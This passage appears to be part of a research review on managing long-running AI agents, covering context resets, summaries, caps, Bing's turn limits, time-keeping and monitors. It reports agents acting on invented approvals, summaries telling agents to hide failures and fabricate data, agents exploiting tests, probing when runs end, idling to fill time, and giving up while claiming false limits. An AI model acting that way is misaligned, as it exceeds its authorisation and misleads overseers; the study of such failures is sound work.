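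Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, looked for something similar in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Their largest stack, of 12 disks, takes at least 4,095 moves. All the solutions fitted within the limits of the six models tested. A panel of other models flagged attempts in which the tested model claimed that the task exceeded its capacity. Flagged attempts were correct about 15 percentage points less often than unflagged attempts by the same model with the same number of disks, and those that were correct were 54% longer.

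The researchers attribute the giving up to poor estimates of token use. Models overestimated the tokens they had used by 24% in flagged attempts and underestimated them by 19% in the others. But they gave these estimates after they had finished, so the errors may not have caused the giving up. Complaints about length might also appear because an attempt is already going badly. Only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures were of this kind, compared with 73% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The puzzle may therefore measure something other than the problem Cognition saw, such as a reluctance to write out thousands of moves.

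Training can weaken the habit. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model on correct solutions that contained no such complaints. On seven-disk puzzles, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 63% to 34%. Accuracy on five-disk puzzles rose from 77% to 83%, a gain of only two puzzles out of 30.

Newer models still react very differently to limits. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four current models a gauge of how full their context was, a warning when it was nearly full, and tools for summarising any part of it. They compared this with a harness that compacted the context automatically. On 90 questions about US public finances, with a 32,000-token limit, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 21% with automatic compaction to 56% when it managed its own context.

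Claude Opus 5.5 rarely used the tools. After the first warning, it usually gave an answer and stopped, although it could have freed space and continued. With small limits, it also scored lower than when the harness did the compacting. These limits were real, so stopping was less of a mistake than it was for Sonnet 4.5, but the outcome was similar.

Models that did use the tools could use them too early, so an agent left to decide when it needs a break may choose badly. The researchers had told the models to consider compacting only when the context was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at 29% of a 128,000-token limit instead of 84%. Without it, and with limits of that size or larger, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower than with automatic compaction.

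### Seven ways to clear a context

The search study by Xia and colleagues, in which shorter contexts made models less likely to give up, is also the best direct comparison of methods. The table below gives average accuracy on the study's three benchmarks, with average tool calls per run in brackets.

| | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4% (16) | 51.8% (20) |
| Summary at a set length | 59.3% (52) | 60.4% (47) |
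| Summary every ten turns | 60.7% (35) | 58.2% (50) |
| Summary after repeated struggles | 59.3% (35) | 60.3% (44) |
| All but the last tool result discarded at a set length | 60.3% (27) | 59.5% (31) |
| Only the last three turns' tool results kept | 60.1% (31) | 59.9% (35) |
| The same, plus a summary at a set length | 62.9% (33) | 60.2% (35) |
| Subtasks given to separate agents | 64.9% (44) | 57.5% (45) |

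All seven methods beat keeping the full history but required more searching. Discarding old tool results, which requires no writing, did about as well as most of the summaries and used fewer calls. Anthropic reports that clearing old tool results improved performance by 29% on its own search test, but it doesn't publish the underlying scores.

Summarizing every ten turns is the closest equivalent of a compulsory break, while summarizing after repeated struggles resembles resting when tired. The fixed schedule did slightly better for Qwen3.5, and summarizing after struggles did slightly better for GLM-4.7. Both differences are within the usual variation between repetitions, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer a fixed schedule.

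Xia and colleagues repeated each question, discarded the doubtful runs, and took the most common remaining answer. Each attempt was in effect a fresh start with no handoff. On the benchmark where models seldom gave up, this approach matched or beat the best of the seven methods of managing the context for the same number of tool calls. On the other two benchmarks, where models gave up more often, the best of those methods did better.

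Clearing the context seems to make much less difference in long coding and research jobs. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs from scratch and train small models. They compacted the context at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. OpenAI's models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and no more than about two at the highest.

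Frequent compaction had no measurable effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It should have raised them if long contexts did much harm in this range, or lowered them if the summaries lost much that the work needed. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction on the research papers, scoring 0.38 out of 1 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. The study used only a few tasks of each kind and ran each twice, so it could easily have missed small effects.

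Salle and colleagues think these tasks are unusually easy for a successor to take over, because the agent's work stays on disk and can be reread. If a search agent's notes leave out a clue, its successor has much less to reread.

### What the notes leave out and make up

Files preserve an agent's work but not the rules it was given. The instructions for the programming tasks banned copying the original program and using the internet, and required an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth nearly all of them, even though the prompt for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Any cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why it started.

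In 44 coding sessions with real users, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6% of requests for features but 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. If a user asks for a new payment page and tells the agent not to touch the customer database, the summary is more likely to drop the second instruction. The simplest precaution is to keep the user's instructions word for word outside the summary.

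Summaries can also contain rules that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied small open models on office and coding tasks with an exact record of what the agent was allowed to do. In one example, a person approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval. The agent's summary recorded a conditional approval but left out the withdrawal, and the agent that took over renamed the folder in two of four runs.

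Chu tested whether such sentences cause unauthorised acts by restoring each task to the moment of the handoff and rerunning the successor with an edited summary. Successors took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs when the summary kept the false approvals. The number fell to 7 when neutral filler replaced those sentences, and was 25 when filler replaced other sentences instead. Successors that received the full history took no unauthorised actions.

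Chu pooled these results after seeing the data, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. False approvals were also rare. In one set of runs, they appeared in 1.3% of the summaries by gpt-oss-20b, the model that wrote most of them. About a fifth of the runs in that set that started from such a summary led to an unauthorised act, which works out to roughly one act per 400 handoffs. The tasks contained deliberate temptations, so the rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

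The opposite mistake was more common. Between 1% and 2.5% of summaries in the same set contained an invented restriction, such as a nonexistent approval requirement, which can lead to pointless requests to reviewers. One likely source was a vague sentence in the instructions, "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with one saying that only the rules or the user's request could require approval, invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks. Requests for necessary approvals hardly changed.

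Larger models have this problem too. Chu cites an OpenAI report that, during training, 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries and 0.27% of another's contained instructions to hide failures and make up missing data. Notes can also pass on attitudes, as they did after the repeated rejections in Free Systems' experiment. Like a doctor taking over a ward, the new agent has to rely on its predecessor's account, but it may be unable to ask questions.

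### What a reset costs

Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes used more tokens writing summaries than solving the problem. When Cognition relied on those summaries alone, performance fell, partly because the model had paraphrased the task and left out important details.

A reset can still reduce the total text that the model processes. *CTXAgent* (2026) identifies the main cost of a long session as the old context that the harness sends again with every call. In the bug-fixing example, where the context starts at 3,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a step, a 100-step run would process 10.2 million tokens. If a reset halfway through added 5,000 tokens of notes and the new agent needed ten extra steps to get oriented, the total would be about 6.6 million. The saving in money would be smaller, because servers can reuse much of their earlier computation as long as the beginning of the context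 stays the same.

But the ten repeated steps take time, and they recur at every reset. If the harness cleared the context every ten steps instead, the same job would take 190 steps, nearly half of them spent catching up. Anthropic lists extra tokens, delay and a more complicated harness among the drawbacks of resets.

### When the model changes

A fixed reset rule can become useless within one generation of models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets designed for Sonnet 4.5 "dead weight" on Opus 4.5. But newer models don't always need less help, and Opus 5.5 still tends to wrap up when it receives a warning. Models released around the same time can also differ. A rule that forced a compaction every 160,000 tokens would have made little difference to GPT-5.4 but lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's scores on research papers.

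Keeping the full record can reduce the harm from a bad reset. Anthropic's hosted agents store a log, outside the context, of everything that happened, so an agent can look up what its summary left out. But a stored history helps only if the agent knows that something is missing. When Salle and colleagues saved the old context to a file and told agents where to find it, the agents' scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell on the research papers.

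Operators therefore need to retest a reset rule whenever they change models. Anthropic's engineer first tried to simplify the harness by cutting many parts at once, and couldn't tell which of them had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. Operators can test resets the same way, by running the same jobs with and without resets and changing nothing else.

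## Caps on time, steps and request rates

A context reset lets a job continue with less text. A cap ends the run, even if the job is unfinished, and a rate limit makes the agent wait. Caps and rate limits are easier to build than a good reset, because an ordinary program can count minutes or model calls, and counting them doesn't require understanding the work. But an agent can use little of one quantity and a lot of another, so choosing what to count matters as much as choosing the limit.

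### What each limit counts

*Setting Limits*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its model-testing software Inspect, describes two ways to limit time. A time limit counts all elapsed time, while a working limit excludes time the agent spends waiting for a free connection to the model, retrying rate-limited requests, or waiting for a person to approve an action. An agent that works for ten minutes and then waits two hours for approval has used 130 minutes of its time limit but only 10 of its working limit. Server speed still affects working time, because a request that succeeds slowly counts in full.

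A working limit can also miss real work. If an agent starts a program in the background and then waits for approval, Inspect doesn't count the time the program runs during the wait. UK AISI therefore tells users to always set a limit on clock time as well, for example 30 minutes alongside a working limit of 10 minutes.

Inspect can also count steps, either as model calls or as messages. Each tool result is a separate message, so a limit of 30 messages allows about 14 steps if the agent uses one tool per step, but only about 7 if it uses three.

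Token limits need the most care. In the bug-fixing example, the context starts at 3,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a step. If the model writes 500 of those 2,000, a cap of 500,000 tokens allows 21 steps when it counts all tokens, 67 when it counts all the output but only a tenth of the input, and 1,000 when it counts only output. Inspect supports all three ways of counting. When all tokens count, doubling the cap to a million allows only nine more steps, because each call processes the whole context again. A cap on money also depends on the model's price, so the same $2 buys more steps when the price falls.

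Limits on retries restrict repetition rather than length. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes OneManCompany, a system that organises agents like the staff of a company with a single human at the top. After three rounds of review, a task goes to a higher supervisor, which is usually another agent. Each agent can run only one task at a time, and the rest wait in a queue. This is close to a workload limit, but it applies to each agent rather than to the company, which can recruit more agents if the human approves. Any cap on single runs has the same gap, because 20 agents with a one-hour cap each can do 20 hours of work in an hour.

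A limit on requests to the model mainly reduces load on the servers. A limit on risky actions, such as deletions or payments, can also reduce the harm done before anybody notices a problem. If an agent may take r such actions a minute and a monitor needs d minutes to react, the agent can take at most r × d actions before the monitor responds. An agent that wrongly deletes one customer record a second would delete 300 in five minutes, but only 10 if it were limited to two a minute. If nobody is watching, the same limit still allows 960 deletions in eight hours, so it needs a monitor or a cap on the total. It also has to cover all the agents together, because 20 agents with separate allowances could delete 40 records a minute.

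An operator can also require a person to check an agent's work after a set number of hours or steps. If a mistake is equally likely at any point between two checks, the agent will keep working for half the interval, on average, before the reviewer can catch it. Shorter intervals waste less work but take more of the reviewer's time. Hourly five-minute checks on 20 agents would take 100 minutes of review an hour, more than one person can do.

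### Current settings and their purpose

The table below compares Inspect's examples with OneManCompany's defaults and the settings from an experiment in *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's harness protects agents from attackers who try to run up the operator's bill with oversized, misleading or false tool results. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| | Inspect | Bounded Autonomy | OneManCompany |
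|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 15 minutes per run | 35 minutes per run | 1 hour per task |
| Single command | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | – |
| Model calls | 300 | 100 | – |
| Tool calls | – | 400 | – |
| Tokens or money | About 500,000 tokens, or $2 | A token budget for each subtask and for the run | A cost budget for the project |
| Second chances | – | 3 recovery attempts per run | 3 review rounds per task |
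| At the limit | The run ends and Inspect scores the output so far | The harness stops the run, or freezes the subtask and may let it recover | The task fails, goes to a supervisor or pauses |

UK AISI offers its numbers only as examples. Its reasons for setting limits are that a model can get stuck on a task it can't realistically complete and that a command can hang forever. Yu and colleagues want to guarantee that every project ends within a bounded time and cost. These are good reasons to stop an agent that is making no progress, but they apply equally to an agent that has just started and one that has worked all day. A 35-minute cap in an experiment is therefore not evidence that agents become unreliable after 35 minutes.

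### Bing's turn limits

Microsoft capped chats with its Bing search engine in February 2023 for a different reason. Just over a week after the new Bing's release, users were reporting angry, fearful and confused replies. Prakash (2023) describes an exchange, first reported by the Washington Post, in which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist.

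Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. The company limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. According to Microsoft, most users would hardly notice the limits because the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

The session limit worked like a forced context reset, since Bing prompted the user to start a new session after the fifth turn. The daily limit can't have protected the model from confusion in the same way, because the fifty-first turn of the day could have come at the start of a session, with almost nothing in the context.

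Some users objected, and Microsoft soon began to relax both limits, raising the session limit sixfold in under four months. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports a rise to 6 turns per session and 60 per day the following week. On 8 March the limits rose to 10 and 120, which a Microsoft executive quoted by Digital Trends attributed to steady progress on quality. They rose to 20 and 200 later that month and to 30 and 300 on 1 June, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*.

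gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* gives a more specific explanation. The model had sometimes mixed up its own answers, the search results and the user's questions, and Microsoft added tags that helped it keep track of who had said what. The article gives the first session limit as 6 instead of 5, so its account needs some caution. If it is right, the cap was a stopgap, and labelling the text removed part of the cause. Because Microsoft was changing the software at the same time, the episode can't show how much the cap itself improved the chatbot's behaviour.

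### Can agents keep their own time?

An operator could tell an agent how long to work instead of enforcing a cap. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this with three current models on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. Each agent attempted each task three times and was told to work for a "full" period, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. It could stop at any time, but a hidden cutoff ended any run that lasted twice as long as the longest period requested for that task. In separate runs without a time instruction, the researchers compared the agents' forecasts of how long they would take with the time they actually took.

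| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Typical miss | 1.18-fold | 1.77-fold | 2.86-fold |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 12.1-fold | 5.0-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median time without a time instruction | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 13 minutes |
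| Forecasts that were too high | 66% | 83% | 63% |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed. It ran over the requested time on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest ones, typically after about 30% of the requested time. It adapted more to the requested time on open-ended jobs, where there is always something left to improve. When the researchers ran Fable 5.1 in Codex and GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code, most of the difference between the two models remained, so it comes mainly from the models rather than their harnesses.

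The instruction was to fill a period of time, so running over isn't quite the same as ignoring a maximum. Even so, an operator who needs a firm limit would be unwise to rely on an instruction, because a model has no internal clock and has to infer the time from its context or check a clock with a tool. When the researchers removed timestamps and similar clues from the records of finished runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates of how long it had worked went from nearly exact to wrong by a factor of about five.

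The agents' forecasts are also a poor basis for a cap. Stopping each run at the agent's predicted finish time would have cut off up to 17% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, 34% of GPT-6 Astra's and 37% of Fable 5.1's. The other runs would have finished, but often because the forecast was several times too long.

An agent can run for the requested time without working for all of it. Of the 158 GPT-6 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, 74 ended with the agent rechecking earlier work, and in 14 the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep. Rechecking may be useful, but a rule requiring a minimum number of hours would sometimes keep an idle agent running.

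Asking agents to work longer rarely improved their work. GPT-6 Astra ran about 12 times as long when asked for the longest duration as when asked for the shortest, but its score rose on only 23% of tasks. It stayed the same on 64% and fell on about 13%. Each agent ran each task only once per duration, so some of the rises are probably chance too. This suggests that a much shorter limit would barely lower scores on many tasks, as long as the agent knew about the limit and could plan for it. On a few tasks, it would lower them a lot. For example, Fable 5.1 scored 36% on one computer-use task when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked for an hour.

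An agent may also discover a limit it hasn't been told about. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents, believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs, that used an outside signal to probe when their runs would end. Operators who hide a cap to keep an agent from rushing can't be sure the cap will stay hidden.

### What a fixed cap gains and loses

The best argument for a fixed cap is that it works even if nobody notices that something is wrong. A program outside the agent can enforce it, so it works despite the agent's poor sense of time and its persistence. The cap limits spending and the number of chances to do something unauthorised, even when the operator hasn't anticipated the kind of failure. This is most useful when monitoring is weak, and the best model that Rahman and colleagues tested located the first mistake in only about a third of runs.

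Caps hurt jobs that need more time. When a run reaches a limit in Inspect, the software scores whatever output exists, nearly always as incorrect. A test run that is cut off only loses a mark, but an agent cut off during real work may have moved half the customer records to a new database, and somebody has to finish the move or undo it.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some idea of how much depends on what happens after an agent is stopped. They used 127 simulated tasks, mostly in customer service, and divided each into subtasks with a token budget. If a subtask runs out of tokens or shows signs of a loop, the harness freezes it and checks which actions took effect. It can then reset the context, keeping only the verified facts, and let the agent continue on a separate budget.

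Without attacks, the budgets did not reduce task completion overall. One model completed 76% of tasks both with and without the full system, and the other completed 86% with it and 83% without. Under the three kinds of attack, the first model completed 58%, 64% and 55% of tasks with the full system, but only 21%, 23% and 31% when recovery was switched off and a stop was final. Without any of these protections, the same model still completed 57% under the most intense version of the first attack. So making stops final saved tokens but lost many tasks that the agent could have completed.

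This comparison doesn't show the effect of the 100-step cap or the 35-minute deadline, because the agents had the same limits with and without the system. The tasks were also short, and attacks were more frequent than in normal work.

Many caps are also arbitrary. A limit of 100 steps could be more than enough to process a refund but far too few to rebuild a shop. To set their token budgets less arbitrarily, Chen and colleagues first ran ordinary tasks of the same type with the same model, measured how many tokens the subtasks needed, and set the budget near the top of that range with a small margin. An operator could set time or step caps the same way, but would have to repeat the measurements for each kind of work and each new model. A cap set this way identifies unusually long runs, which are not necessarily unsafe.

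An automatic restart can cancel a cap, as it did with Bouke's limit on attempts. Chen and colleagues' system gives each subtask its ordinary budget only once. Restarting the agent, renaming the subtask or making a new plan doesn't renew it, and all the recovery attempts in a run share one allowance, equal to 10% of the total tokens. A time cap would also be harder to evade if the operator attached it to the job rather than to the agent doing it.

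### Stopping at signs of trouble

A harness can instead stop a run when something seems to have gone wrong. Chen and colleagues check whether the agent repeats an identical call, gets the same error again, or keeps acting without any verified change in the customer's records. A program can detect these simple signs without using another model. OpenAI's monitor, which reviews the whole run and can halt it, looks for subtler problems. Developers of open models could also try signals from inside the model, such as the Fatigue Index, but so far that index mainly detects repetition.

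Stopping a run only when a monitor flags a problem can let productive runs continue, but any monitor will miss some bad runs and stop some harmless ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 1,000 runs go badly wrong, and a monitor catches 80% of those but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. It would stop 16 bad runs and 49 harmless ones, and miss 4 bad runs. A fixed cap that ended the longest fifth of runs would stop 200, at least 180 of them harmless, and would miss every failure that came before the cap. The monitor does much better here, but if it caught only 10% of the bad runs, it would stop 2 of them and the same 49 harmless ones, and the operator would need some other limit.

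Signs of trouble can also come too late to save many tokens. Chen and colleagues fed agents false errors to provoke repeated attempts. At the highest intensity, their system used only 5% fewer tokens than the unprotected agent, though it completed slightly more tasks (48% against 43%). It used 77% fewer tokens when the problem was oversized tool results, which were easier to contain. For Xia and colleagues' search agents, waiting for signs of struggle worked only about as well as following a fixed schedule.

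An operator can use both kinds of stop, relying on specific warning signs for most decisions and setting a generous fixed cap for the failures they miss. The cap then only needs to be low enough to keep the worst case tolerable, and few ordinary runs should reach it. A person who receives an alarm can also intervene without ending the run, for example by answering a question or removing the agent's access to the payment system.

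### The autonomy budget

Software engineer Happy Bhati proposes deciding how far an agent may go by weighing what further work would bring against what it would cost. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, calls this an "autonomy budget". It covers money, risk and human attention, and the operator chooses the plan with the highest value of

V − λC − μL − νH

V is the expected value of work that passes all the required checks, C is the cost of computation, L is the expected loss from failures, and H is the human attention needed. The weights λ, μ and ν express how much the organisation cares about C, L and H. Security rules and other compulsory limits stay outside the sum, so a job's high value can't justify breaking them.

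In an invented example, an agent has worked on the online shop for five hours, and the finished job would be worth $500. Another hour would cost $15 in computation and $30 for 20 minutes of a reviewer's time. It would also carry a 0.5% chance of a $2,000 mistake, an expected cost of $10. With all the weights at 1, the hour costs $55. If the agent has a 10% chance of finishing in that hour, the expected gain is $50 and the operator should stop it. If the chance is 30%, the expected gain is $150 and the agent should continue. If reviewers are so overloaded that the operator counts their time at five times its price, the hour costs $175 and the operator should stop the agent even with a 30% chance of finishing. The five hours already worked matter only as evidence about the next hour.

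That chance of success is hard to estimate. Agents' forecasts of their own running time are often wrong by a factor of three, and an agent that has just repeated a failed attempt may be about to find the answer or may never find it. Bhati suggests judging the chance by whether test results are improving, how often the agent rewrites the same code, how many attempts have failed, how fast the context is growing and how much work seems to remain. Depending on these, the operator could let the agent continue, switch to another model, reset the context or call a person.

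Bhati acknowledges that the best rule for combining these signs is an open research question, and the proposal comes with no experiments. One reason to look for such a rule comes from the results of SWE-Marathon, a test of very long coding jobs that the paper cites. Its runs used an average of 27 million tokens, and no setup tested succeeded on the first try more than 30% of the time. In about 14% of runs, the agents exploited the tests instead of doing the job, so a stopping rule based only on improving test results could favor those runs.

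In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that help run computer networks and cloud services, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) propose tying an agent's budget to its authority. For each level of autonomy, an "operational assurance contract" would specify the permitted tools, the evidence and independent checks required before an action, a budget for carrying it out, and who must be able to undo it. An agent that only reads logs could then have a generous budget, while one that changes a live network would have a tighter budget and more checks. The evidence in the survey is comparatively strong for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete for those that change configurations.
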